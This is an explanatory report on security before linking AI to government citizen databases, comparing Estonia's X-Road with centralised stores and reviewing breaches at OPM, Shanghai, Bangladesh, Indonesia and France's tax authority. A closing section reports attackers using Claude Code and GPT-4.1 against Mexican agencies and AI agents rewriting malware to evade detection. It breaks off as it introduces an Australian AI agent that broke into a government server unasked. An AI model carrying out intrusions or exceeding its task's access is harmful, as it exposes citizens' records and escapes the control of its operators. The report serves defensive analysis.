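# Security before deployment: connecting AI to national data systems

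## What does "security first" mean when a government connects AI to citizen data?

A national data system is a government's records on most of its population, together with the software that stores and shares them. It usually includes a population register, tax files, benefit records, registers of land and vehicles and, in countries with public health care, medical histories. *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016), a plain-language guide to Estonia's system, lists the minimum a state needs: a unique number for each person, numbers for land, vehicles, businesses and addresses, and a record of how these relate, such as who married whom and who paid which duty.

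Governments are now connecting language models to these records. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, which enables it to answer questions, summarise files and write computer code. The records are sensitive, and governments have lost them before. A data breach occurs when someone obtains, alters or destroys personal data without authority. It can be caused by a hacker, a curious employee or a clerk who sends a file to the wrong address. A data protection law sets the conditions on which an organisation may collect and use information about identifiable people, gives those people rights over it, and requires the organisation to keep it safe. The European Union's GDPR is the best-known example.

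"Security first" means that a government should secure its data before connecting AI to it. Most officials would probably agree, but it is harder to say what the rule requires of them, because the data may sit in one database or in a thousand, "connecting" can mean several quite different arrangements, and security work has no clear end point.

### Two designs for a national data system

Some governments combine records from many agencies in one central database or copy. The United States has been moving this way. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described the Trump administration as working towards "a single searchable, or perhaps AI-queryable, super database". Pell's *Privacy under siege* examines the same effort in light of the Privacy Act, the 1974 law that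 limits how federal agencies share records about individuals.

A central store is attractive because a question that spans tax, housing and health needs only one query. But keeping the data together also means that an intruder can reach all of it and can attempt a bulk extraction, copying out a large share of the database rather than single records.

Other governments leave each agency's records where they are and link them through a data exchange layer, software that lets agencies query one another's databases without merging them. The usual model is Estonia's X-Road (X-tee in Estonian), which has run since 2001, according to the government's own short description, e-Estonia's *X-road*. Veldre traces the Estonian dislike of central databases partly to 1996, when television viewers learned that a hacker had compiled an illegal database of citizens' private details.

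He explains the mechanism with a lost pet. A town finds a stray animal with a microchip. To reach the owner, staff need the pet register, which links the chip to a person, and the population register, which links the person to an address. Before its software can request any data, the town must join X-Road, receive a cryptographic certificate that identifies it, make a separate agreement with each register, and prove to the population register that a public task requires the data. Each request then goes through a gateway machine, which encrypts it and sends it over the ordinary internet to the register's own gateway. The operators keep a central list of members, but the records pass directly between the two parties, according to *X-Road Myth Busting* by NIIS, the institute that maintains the software. Nortal's *What is X-Road?*, a software company's analysis of the public logs, reports an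 average of 21.27 million requests a day among 1,083 organisations between December 2025 and May 2026.

X-Road limits how its members can query a register, which matters a good deal for AI. Members cannot ask free-form questions and must choose from request templates that engineers have written in advance. Veldre gives "find all black cats on the White Street" as an example of a forbidden request. The log records who used which template, when, and on behalf of which organisation.

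The design does not entirely remove the danger of the central store. Veldre notes that the check a police officer runs when writing a speeding ticket belongs to a class of requests that can query 37 databases together. A program with enough agreements could therefore still assemble a full picture of a person. It would have to use approved templates and logged requests, which should make bulk extraction slower and easier to notice.

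### Four ways to connect AI to the records

The lightest connection is retrieval, in which software fetches stored documents or records and gives them to a model to answer from. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (updated December 2025) explains that retrieval leaves the model unchanged and only supplements it with outside information. America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026, draws its answers from more than 29,000 official websites, according to *The state's new operating system* (2026), an opinion article in Geo News. Retrieval over public pages puts little private data at risk. But at the launch the president also signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*), and a service that deals with a particular person's case usually needs that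 person's file.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, reports that SkillsFuture Singapore, a state agency for adult training, already uses retrieval over private files to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter and processes the data 62.5 times faster. The agency bought the model but keeps the case files in its own private database, and the model runs in a controlled environment, so that citizens' information does not reach the model's supplier.

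A model can also write database queries. An official asks a question in ordinary language, such as how many pensioners in one district have no registered doctor. The model translates it into a query, the database runs the query, and the model puts the result into a sentence. The official needs neither a programmer nor a template, so this connection removes the restriction that X-Road imposes. The permissions of the account that runs the model's queries now determine what the official can find out. If that account can read the whole table, then in principle anyone who can phrase the question can read it too. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs.

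An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as querying a database or sending a message. An agent handling a benefits file might ask the claimant for a missing document, correct an address and schedule a payment. Lu and colleagues warn that this ability to act can lead to unintended changes in a system as well as data breaches. It also makes prompt injection more dangerous, which is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model follows it as an instruction.

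Training differs from all of these because it uses the records to build the model. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on NHS data for about 57 million people in England, with personal information removed. Foresight learns to predict a patient's next medical event from earlier ones. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* compares this to the way a chat model predicts the next word.

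Training a model on government records is also harder to undo than giving a tool access to them. An administrator who finds a fault in a retrieval tool, a query writer or an agent can close its account, which ends its access immediately. Closing an account doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the records, so the agency has to retire the model or train it again. Doing the work in the wrong order is therefore harder to correct with training than with a chat assistant, other things being equal.

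### One rule in three versions

To say that data is secure, a government needs a security baseline, which is a stated minimum of protections that a system must meet, with someone who checks it. People disagree about what the minimum should include because they fear different threats. In *Security, functionality and scale?*, a talk on Britain's attempt to link the whole nation's medical records, Anderson observed that the government and its contractors boasted of keeping hackers out, while doctors and patients' groups worried about abuse by the many insiders with authorised access. Under a baseline that covered only hackers, a system that the doctors thought unsafe would have passed. An AI connection is more like an insider than a hacker because it has a valid login, and it works much faster than a clerk.

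In the strict order, AI gets no access to the data until the system meets the security baseline. In the staged order, AI access widens step by step, and each step needs its own evidence of security. In the parallel order, AI gets access while engineers are still repairing the system.

Fixing security before connecting the AI matters for two reasons. The first is exposure. A connection adds a new route to the records, so a weakness that was hard to reach may become easy to reach. The second is leverage. A minister who wants the AI launch will find money for dull security work if the launch depends on it, but may lose interest in that work after the launch if it does not. Where a government already funds its repairs, leverage adds little and the case for waiting rests on exposure alone.

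The case for the strict order is stronger if AI access has led to losses through weaknesses that a baseline check would have caught, and if governments that insisted on the check then fixed those weaknesses and launched. It is weaker if governments waited a long time without repairing anything, or if systems passed their check and lost the data anyway. A large theft from a database with no AI attached is limited evidence, because it shows that the data was unsafe but not whether an AI connection would have made matters worse. There is also an objection of principle. Veldre cites "Anderson's Rule", named after the same Ross Anderson, which holds that a large system becomes insecure if its designers aim for easy access and unusable if they make it watertight. If that is right, a big system meant to be easy to query may never meet a cautious checker's standard.

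A staged rollout can be judged by whether evidence changed the plan at any step. For example, a pilot might expose a fault while it can affect only a few records, or officials might postpone an expansion. If every step goes ahead regardless of the evidence, the stages only set the schedule. Staging also fails when a danger appears only at full scale, because small trials can't reveal it.

There is a serious argument for connecting the AI while security repairs are still under way. Much government data sits in legacy systems, meaning old software or hardware that is hard or impossible to protect by current methods. Replacing these systems can take many years, during which citizens go without better services and the data remains open to theft anyway. Defenders of this approach need to show repairs that finished on schedule after launch, and benefits large enough to justify the risk in the meantime.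 Repairs that fell behind schedule after launch would weaken their case, and a theft through the AI's own access would weaken it more.

### Who asks for which order

Larry Ellison, co-founder of the database company Oracle, made the best-known case for moving quickly in a conversation with the former British prime minister Tony Blair at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2025. He argued that a country's data is scattered over thousands of databases, where AI models cannot easily use it. "That's the missing link", he said, "we need to unify all national data" (World Governments Summit 2025, *Oracle CTO*, press release). He called unification "the first thing a country needs to do" (Kumar 2025, *WGS 2025*). After that, a government could "ask whatever question you like" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*). His proposal,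 a central store that takes free-form questions, is nearly the opposite of X-Road.

Ellison said data centres "need to be in every country and they need to be secure". He also called current digital tools primitive and wanted biometric logins to replace passwords, which are too easy to steal. One can read him as arguing that consolidation itself improves security, because one new store on modern equipment would replace thousands of weak ones. That argument is worth considering, though Oracle sells the equipment. But he named no standard that the store must meet before AI is connected to it, and no one to check that it does. Quiroz-Gutierrez raises the concern that centralised data could embolden hackers. Of the three versions, Ellison's proposal comes nearest to the parallel order.

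Tamara Lilly, whose office audits cybersecurity at the US Department of Health and Human Services, spoke at a conference on 16 April 2026. *HHS Watchdog Advises CIOs to Secure Data Before AI Implementation* (GovCIO Media & Research, 2026) presents her advice in its headline and opening as a strict order, in which agencies must set clear guidelines to keep data secure before they use AI. That is the reporter's wording. Lilly herself said that AI systems operate "faster than our current traditional controls are effective", and that agencies should plan and buy protections at the beginning, not "as an afterthought". She supported giving AI systems power to act, and she urged agencies to treat audits as a continuous process instead of a single pass or fail. A strict order requires a point at which the system passes, which a continuous audit doesn't have, so her position seems to be a strict start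 followed by something like the staged order.

Six cyber agencies from five countries recommend securing AI agents before deployment and then expanding their use gradually. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list protections that an organisation needs before it brings in any agent, including least privilege, encryption, credentials that expire when a job ends and a regularly tested incident plan. After launch, they recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen them and when to pull back. They also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which, taken literally, rules out work with tax and health records for now. The agencies admit that methods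 for evaluating agents are still so immature that their gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is a problem for any plan that relies on checking agents, whether before or after launch.

Analysts at the think tank Chatham House raise a different objection. They doubt that governments should pool data for AI as readily as they do. Hackers can break into closed repositories too, and a later government can revoke the privacy controls under which an earlier one collected the data. No security baseline protects against that revocation, because the people misusing the records would be their lawful owners. The analysts add that more data does not always produce better AI, so the promised benefit may never arrive. On this view, a government should decide whether a project needs pooled data before it debates whether security or deployment comes first.

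### Four tests for a government's record

Officials in all these camps say they take security seriously, so it is hard to tell from their statements which order a government followed. Four questions about what the government did are more useful.

1. Was there a baseline? A government needs a written minimum that applied to the system before the AI reached the data. Estonia had one for its exchange layer: a witness describing X-Road to Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, said that anyone who wants to connect must first implement security rules and come up to standard.

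2. Did anyone check it? The National Audit Office of Estonia found that, in several cases, nobody had checked the security level of private institutions when they joined X-Road. A baseline on paper and a check in practice are separate facts, even in a country that other governments copy.

3. Could a failed check stop the launch? An auditor may have the power to refuse, or only the power to write a report that the minister reads after the opening ceremony. Contracts and announced launch dates can also take the power away without anyone changing the rules.

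4. Did a failed check ever stop one? An unbroken run of passes is hard to interpret, since good systems and lenient checkers both produce it. A refusal, a delay or a narrower launch is much better evidence, provided that a security finding caused it. The Foresight project shows why the cause matters. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* lists the work as "currently paused", and a pause over consent or funding would say nothing about whether a security check had any force.

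## How has citizen data been stolen from governments?

Between 2012 and 2026, governments in the United States, China, Bangladesh, Indonesia and France each suffered a large breach. None of the published accounts describes a theft through a connected AI system, but the cases show whether each government had a security baseline at the time and whether anyone enforced it.

The number of records exposed in a breach can be much larger than the number of people affected, because a record is a row in a database and one person may have many rows. In September 2026, researchers reported that a badly configured passenger database linked to Vietnam had exposed more than 220 million travel records, according to Slashdot's *220 Million Traveler Records Exposed In Vietnam-Linked APIS Leak* (2026). The records ran from 2017 to 2026, so a frequent flyer would appear dozens of times. Breach figures can also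 be unreliable because thieves selling data have a reason to exaggerate and embarrassed ministries have a reason to disclose as little as possible.

### The American personnel files

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US federal government's human resources department, also kept the files of background investigations for security clearances. Applicants for a clearance list their relatives, past addresses, debts and foreign contacts. The OPM breach compromised information on more than 21.5 million people, including employees' families and friends, according to *House Report Criticizes OPM Handling of Massive Data Breach Last Year* (2016), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. The government confirmed this figure.

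The fullest account is the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican majority staff wrote after a year's investigation. Attackers first got into OPM's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM learned of an intrusion only in March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team warned it, and its staff watched the intruders for two months while planning how to expel them. Meanwhile, in May 2014, someone else logged in with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background checks. OPM expelled the group it was watching but missed the second intruder, who copied the background files that summer, personnel files in December and fingerprints in March 2015. Staff noticed suspicious traffic in April 2015, about eleven months after the May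 login.

OPM had a security baseline and auditors who checked it. Every federal agency has an inspector general, an auditor who works inside the agency but independently of its managers, and the law requires a security audit each year. Esser (2015), the official in charge of these audits, explained the central rule in *OPM*, written testimony to the House committee. On paper, assessors must examine every federal system and confirm that it meets the applicable security standards before it may operate. This approval is called an authorisation, and major systems must renew it every three years.

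The audit published in November 2014, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), found that 21 systems had been due for authorisation that year and that 11 had missed the deadline and were running without one. That was 23 percent of the agency's 47 major systems. Some of the 11 were among the most sensitive:

- Two were support systems that hosted other applications. More than 65 percent of all the systems OPM itself operated sat on one or the other.
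- Two belonged to the office that ran the background investigations.
- One belonged partly to the auditors themselves. It tracked their own recommendations and held no personal data.

The auditors called this a material weakness, their most serious grade, and recommended that the director consider shutting down any system without a valid authorisation. The agency's technology office replied that its managers would work to keep authorisations current and to ensure "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". It wanted to be able to extend authorisations while it rebuilt the network, and did not think the lapse "rises to the level of a Material Weakness". The auditors kept the grade, citing the breaches at OPM that had already become public that year. Esser told Congress the following June that the agency had shut down none of the systems.

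Shutting down the systems in November 2014, as advised, would have been too late to save the background files, which had already been stolen. It might have protected the personnel files or the fingerprints, if they were on those systems. An expired authorisation also means only that nobody has checked a system's security recently, not that the system has a vulnerability.

Other findings bear more directly on the theft, because the intruder used someone's login. Since the start of the 2012 fiscal year, federal rules had required agencies to use a smart card as well as a password for access to their systems. By late 2014 more than 95 percent of OPM workstations required the card to join the network, but none of the 47 major applications did. Esser said that requiring the card everywhere would help a great deal, since an attacker would then need more than a username and password. By his figures,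 36 of the 47 major systems had a valid authorisation although no major application met the card rule, so assessors must have been approving systems that lacked a mandatory protection.

The agency also had no accurate list of its servers and databases. Its tool for combining warning signs from across the agency received data from only 80 percent of major systems. Managers told the auditors that they scanned every server for weaknesses each month, but the auditors found that some scans weren't working and some servers had never been scanned.

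The auditors first reported a material weakness in security management in 2007. They added poor authorisation files as a material weakness in 2010 and dropped the concern in 2012 after the files improved, but the problem returned in 2014. The offices that ran each programme had long been responsible for its security, and the person in charge of it often had no security background and another full-time job. By 2014 the agency was moving that work to a central team, and the auditors credited the change with real improvement.

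Committee staff concluded that OPM could have delayed or even prevented the theft with "basic, required security controls" and faster use of newer tools, according to a passage quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). They also accused the agency of misleading Congress about the scale of the damage. Krebs on Security (2016), a journalist's site, summarized their account as a series of blunders, from senior leadership down to outdated technology.

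The director resigned in July 2015, as CIO Dive reported. OPM's technology office had put authorisations on hold while it modernised the network in response to the breaches. Esser supported the modernisation but objected to the pause, because the rebuilding was likely to take a long time. In April 2015 the chief information officer extended every authorisation that had already expired, along with those due to expire up to September 2016, according to a passage of the next audit reprinted by beSpacific, a legal research blog. That audit, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit*, counted up to 23 major systems without a valid authorisation, about twice as many as before the breach became public. A year later there were still 18, which Esser traced to the 2015 moratorium, as Federal News Network reported.

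### Shanghai, Bangladesh and Indonesia

At the end of June 2022, an anonymous user of a hacking forum offered to sell what he said was the Shanghai police database for ten bitcoin, then about $200,000. He claimed it held records on one billion people and several billion case files, and he posted a sample of 750,000 records. Reporters telephoned people in the sample, and several confirmed their details, so at least part of the material was real. The Chinese authorities never confirmed the breach or gave a figure.

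Security researchers told American news organisations that a dashboard for managing the database had been accessible on the public internet without a password from at least April 2021 until June 2022. The head of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said instead that a government developer had published the login details in a technical blog post. Either mistake would have breached China's rules, which grade government networks by sensitivity and set security requirements for each grade. I have found no sign that officials knew of the fault in advance.

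 Censors blocked searches for the leak on Chinese social media, and within days the cabinet called for stronger protection of personal information.

The Bangladeshi government office that registers births and deaths exposed citizens' names, phone numbers and national identity numbers on a public web page, so nobody had to break in to get them. Viktor Markopoulos, a security researcher, found the page on 27 June 2023 when it came up in a Google search for a software error. He estimated that the leak affected about 50 million people, though this is not an official count. He told the government's computer emergency team, but the data was still public when the news site TechCrunch published the story on 7 July. Officials then took it offline.

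Nobody has established how long the page had been open before Markopoulos found it. The minister responsible for technology said that no one had hacked the site and blamed a weakness in the site itself. The registration office was on the government's list of 29 bodies whose computers counted as critical infrastructure, so it had a formal duty to protect them. The Election Commission, which runs the national identity database, said that its server was intact. That may well be true, but the registration office had still published people's identity numbers.

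On 20 June 2024 a ransomware group encrypted data at a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia, where the government had gathered the systems of many agencies while it built a permanent centre. The attack disrupted more than 230 public bodies, and queues formed at airports when immigration systems failed. Officials did not confirm a theft or say how many citizens' records were involved. They said the intruders had begun trying to disable the centre's security software three days before the encryption, and a senior minister blamed the way one user had handled a password.

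Poor backups made the intrusion much more damaging. The head of the national cyber agency told parliament that 98 percent of the data in the centre had not been backed up. The communications minister said backup space was available but optional, and many agencies had not found the money for it. The chair of the parliamentary committee called this "stupidity". The government refused to pay the $8 million ransom, and in early July the group released a decryption key for free. The president ordered an audit, the government made backups compulsory, and a senior official at the communications ministry resigned. This happened in the months before Indonesia's data protection law took full effect.

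### France's tax authority, twice in one year

France's national bank-account register, FICOBA, lists every bank account opened in the country. In late January 2026 an intruder began reading it with the stolen login of a civil servant who had access through information sharing between ministries. The tax authority, DGFiP, disclosed the intrusion on 18 February in *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires (FICOBA)* (2026). It said the incident concerned 1.2 million accounts, with holders' names, addresses, account numbers and in some cases tax identifiers. The number of people affected may differ, since one person can hold several accounts and a couple can share one. The authority restricted access once it detected the intruder, which must have been within about three weeks.

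On 15 April the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, wrote to his ministers urging them to put two-factor login on the state's sensitive systems, so that a stolen password would no longer be enough to get in. La Lettre published the letter in *Avant la cyberattaque de la DGFiP, le warning de Sébastien Lecornu* (2026). By the time he wrote it, intruders had already shown that passwords did little to protect the tax authority's systems. On 25 August, four months after the letter and nearly two weeks after a hacker had announced another theft, the authority's head and the budget minister called an urgent meeting to deploy two-factor login for tax staff.

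That hacker, who used the name Zerobytes, posted his claim on 12 August. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, investigated. According to its *Actes malveillants observés sur le système d’information* (2026), he had obtained several dozen staff logins over three months, probably through spyware on computers that the tax authority did not manage. He had also broken into another ministry, which gave him a way onto the network that French government departments share. From there he explored tax applications for several weeks, and in late June he copied data on about 353,000 individuals and 252,000 professionals from a tool that handles taxpayers' enquiries. Early press reports, including Stan's *French tax agency breach* (2026), gave a figure of 678,000 records.

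In June, the authority's security team reset the password of the account the hacker was using and checked one of the routes he could have taken. It did not check the shared government network, which he had used to copy the files. The team therefore shut him out without realising he had taken anything, and he made the theft public himself seven weeks later.

Land-registry data was also stolen, between 27 July and 8 August. The intruder got in through the computer of a surveyor at a private firm, which let them bypass a second login check that worked by message. Zerobytes claimed to have records on more than two million property owners, according to CyberInsider's *French tax agency confirms breach as hacker claims 2 million victims*. ANSSI confirmed the theft, but the two million figure comes from the hacker.

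ANSSI concluded that the attack was not sophisticated. Two portals lacked strong login, and sensitive applications were not partitioned from the shared network. The tax authority's monitoring team was not watching the portal that the hacker used for the June theft. Nothing connected the warning signs, which included logins at night, abnormal volumes and automated copying on an industrial scale. ANSSI acknowledged that its own monitoring also missed the thefts. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Des mots de passe volés ont suffi, et personne n'a rien vu* that no one acted on several warning signs.

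The action plan covers wider monitoring, strong authentication and limits on how much data an application can release. Rahmoune (2026) reported in *Piratage de la DGFiP* that the data protection regulator was preparing in September to inspect the tax authority's offices. In *Graves failles de sécurité des systèmes d'information de la DGFiP*, Bloch, a member of parliament, asked the minister on 1 September which protections the authority had deployed after the FICOBA theft and how far it had rolled out strong authentication by the time of the next intrusion.

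### What the breaches have in common

| Breach | Size, and who vouches for it | Way in | Time unnoticed | Weakness known beforehand? | Baseline, and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | More than 21.5 million people; official | Contractor's stolen login | About 11 months | Yes: auditors had reported missing card login | Yes; the agency shut down no system that lacked authorisation |
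| Shanghai police, 2022 | One billion people; seller's claim only | Open dashboard or published login details | Over a year, if the dashboard was the route | Not established | Yes, a national graded scheme; not applied here |
| Bangladesh birth and death registration, 2023 | About 50 million people; researcher's estimate | Public web page | Unknown; open for at least 10 more days after discovery | The researcher had reported it before publication | Listed as critical infrastructure; the page was open anyway |
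| Indonesia's temporary data centre, 2024 | More than 230 public bodies disrupted; no count of records | A user's password, by officials' account | About three days | Yes: agencies had chosen to go without backups | Backups were optional |
| France's tax authority, 2026 | 1.2 million accounts, then 353,000 individuals and 252,000 professionals; official | Stolen staff logins | Up to three weeks, then seven weeks | Yes: the FICOBA theft and the April letter | The prime minister had urged two-factor login; two portals lacked strong login |

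Stolen or mishandled logins played a part in the American, Indonesian and French cases, and possibly in Shanghai. A system that relies on a password can't distinguish its owner from a thief, so the thief can read whatever the owner can. Least privilege therefore matters even when all staff are honest. The French civil servant whose login was used to access FICOBA presumably didn't need to consult 1.2 million accounts in a few weeks.

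Exposed interfaces caused the Bangladesh breach and probably the Shanghai one. They are easy to fix, and an outsider can find them with a search engine. A ministry that doesn't know which of its systems are connected to the internet will not find them first. The US Office of Personnel Management's incomplete list of servers suggests how easily an agency can lose track of its systems.

A government's data is only as safe as the least careful supplier or partner that holds it or can log in to it. OPM's intruder came in as a contractor, and the French land records were taken through a surveyor's office. A simpler failure exposed data from CitySourced, a platform through which residents report potholes and code violations to American local governments. In October 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding a CitySourced database open to anyone, with no password or encryption. According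 to *Over 42 million records exposed by local government technology platform* (Quinlan, 2026), it held about 42 million documents and nearly 450,000 further files, including the names and addresses of people who had made complaints.

The documents dated from 2016 to 2026, and one resident may account for many of them. Granicus, the company that owns the platform, said it had fixed the problem in August, told all the customers involved, and seen no sign that anyone else had opened the data. It did not explain how the database had become public, and it declined to say how many governments were affected. Fowler did not establish how long the database had been public. A city that buys such a service can write a baseline into the contract, but it will struggle to check that the supplier meets it if the supplier won't answer such questions.

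Old technology was a less common factor in these breaches than one might expect. It contributed at OPM, where the auditors also found many servers that were late in receiving security patches. But the Shanghai database reportedly ran on a commercial cloud, and Indonesia's data centre was itself a project to bring scattered systems together. Both cases weaken the security argument for Ellison's unified store. In Surabaya, consolidation let one intrusion reach hundreds of agencies at once. OPM's experience supports a narrower version of his idea, because security there improved when one team took responsibility for it, which is possible without putting all the records in one place.

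The lack of an alarm on bulk extraction was the biggest reason intrusions became mass thefts. A clerk opens files one at a time, so hundreds of thousands of records leaving through one account should stand out. In Singapore's 2018 health breach, a database administrator noticed the unusual queries and stopped them, but only after about a week. In France, nobody noticed until the hacker advertised the stolen data. Limits on the volume of data extracted, such as those in the French action plan, work even when the thief has a valid password and the monitoring team misses the theft.

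### Why rules went unenforced

Indonesia was the only case where the missing protection was clearly optional. In the others, an existing rule, formal designation or instruction from the top of government should have covered the weakness. Applying the baseline they already had would have helped those governments more than writing a better one.

The OPM auditors explained most clearly why that doesn't happen. The offices that owned the systems had to arrange and pay for their own authorisations. Many started too late or budgeted too little, and they faced no consequences for missing the deadline. The auditors proposed making compliance part of each system owner's performance assessment, but they could only make recommendations. The director had the power to close a system and was also responsible for everything it did.

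There was a respectable reason not to use that power. Federal offices needed the background investigations, and closing the systems behind them would have delayed hiring for sensitive posts. In August 2026, the French authorities cut off staff and partners from the portal involved in the thefts, and ANSSI recorded significant effects on the tax authority's services and on the partner organisations. An official choosing between certain disruption today and a possible theft next year will often keep the system running, and in most years that choice will look right.

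A new AI connection is easier to refuse because no one depends on it yet, which is a point in favour of the strict order. The US government already had a similar rule for smart cards, which required new systems to accept them before going into operation, although Esser gave no figures on whether OPM's new systems had complied. But if the check finds that the underlying database has weak logins, refusing the AI only avoids adding another route in, and a thief with a stolen password has the same access as before.

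Enforcement can also lead agencies to complete the paperwork without securing their systems. After the moratorium, OPM ran a "sprint" to renew its lapsed authorisations. GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that auditors found the assessors had lacked enough accurate and complete information to judge the risks properly. The auditors also saw "a significant risk, if not likelihood" that the tests behind the authorisation of the agency's main networks had missed weaknesses a thorough test would have caught.

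## What changes when attackers use AI?

After breaking into a government network, an intruder who wants to steal a database has to work out which of several hundred machines holds the records, which passwords open it, and how to copy the data out. That used to take a skilled team or a lot of time. AI models can now do much of this work. One of the best-documented cases is a campaign against Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026.

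### Nine agencies in Mexico

The account comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up whose researchers found the attacker's files on the open internet, including long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Gambit published a summary in February 2026 and a technical report in April. *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a digest of the technical report by the security company SOCRadar, describes how the attacker divided the work between two models.

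The attacker broke in using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. Over 34 sessions the attacker typed 1,088 prompts, and the model executed 5,317 commands, about five for each prompt. It generated about three quarters of the commands run remotely on the agencies' machines. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze the data. A script collected technical details, such as settings, running programs and passwords, from 305 servers inside the federal tax authority, and GPT-4.1 turned them into 2,597 reports. Gambit's chief strategy officer told Bloomberg that the reports listed the next machines to attack and the logins to use (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). The attacker then gave the reports to Claude, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

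The attacker also had 20 exploits, programs that each take advantage of a particular flaw. All 20 flaws were already in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so the agencies could have looked them up. Near the end, the attacker built a service that pulled taxpayers' details from the authority's live systems on request and used it to forge tax certificates with current data.

Several of the agencies say none of this happened to them. The table compares Gambit's list, as given by SOCRadar, with the responses reported by Claims Journal and SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation*.

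| Agency | What Gambit says the attacker took or reached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records; 52 million directory records | No comment at first; dismissed the report, according to SC Media |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property owners' records | No immediate comment |
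| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach; said only federal networks were affected |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records copied; tens of millions within reach | Said it had found no unauthorised access |
| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 accounts with readable passwords | No immediate comment |
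| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 bid records | No immediate comment |
| Tamaulipas state | The system that manages staff accounts | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | An email server | None reported |

Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million tax records can't each represent a different living person. A tax register also lists companies, and it may keep entries for people who have died or registered twice. Gambit's February summary put the whole theft at 150 gigabytes. Even if that were all tax records, each would average less than 800 bytes, enough for a name, a number and an address but not for a tax return, unless the files were compressed. The civil registry figure is less certain. SOCRadar gives about 220 million records, while the passage that Live Science quotes from the report lists only 295, perhaps because a word was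 left out.

Gambit had a commercial reason to want attention. It released the February research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic's statement that it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts supports Gambit's main claim, that someone used Claude to attack these networks. OpenAI also banned accounts, but said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, which is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account of GPT-4.1 reading the details of 305 servers. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examined part of the evidence and concluded that AI had carried out core parts of the intrusion. Gambit is the only source for the record counts.

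Banning the accounts may not have ended the campaign. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, connected the February intrusions to a group that was still obtaining certificates for its servers in June.

### A stolen login in North Africa

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a quite different attacker, a group that the company links to Russian state espionage. The group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. One target outside Europe was a North African government's technology authority. The group stole logins for the authority's remote-access system and used them to take over the central server that manages its accounts. From there it copied more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry details of more than half a million companies.

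Anthropic did not name the country. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) drew attention to the case in October, noting that some 45 African governments now run digital services and that each new service will increase their exposure. It also quoted a technology executive who said that fully automated attacks had not yet arrived, which matches Anthropic's description of people choosing the targets and reviewing the results.

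As in the breaches at the US personnel office and the French tax authority, the attackers got in with someone else's password. AI made it easier to go further. The Russian-linked group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it escaped detection. Defenders have long relied on new detection rules to force attackers to spend time and money on new tools. Anthropic argues that defenders now have to spend that time and money instead.

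AI also weakens the protection that some old government software had because few outsiders understood it. SOCRadar reports that the Mexican attacker asked AI to explain systems he did not know and got usable answers. Anthropic concludes that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet. A ministry that has left a 30-year-old benefits system alone because nobody remembers how it works should probably not rely on attackers being unable to understand it.

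Attacks have also become cheaper. AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000 in model fees, or less than $50 each, according to TechCentral's *This is what an AI-run hacking spree looks like* (2026). At that price, attackers can target even a small registry office without weighing whether it is worth the trouble.

Anthropic was able to detect these operations and ban the attackers because they were using its own service. Developers lose that control when attackers use openly available models. Hackers linked to Kazakhstan used an open-source agent, running mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to help spy on Central Asian governments and steal documents. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that researchers discovered this only because the group had left a server exposed. *Artificial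 Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a June conference paper, cites forecasts that models comparable to the leading ones, but without their access restrictions, will spread within six to twelve months.

### The Australian agent that nobody sent

In Mexico and North Africa, a person wanted the data, but in Australia an AI agent broke into a government server while doing research someone had requested.

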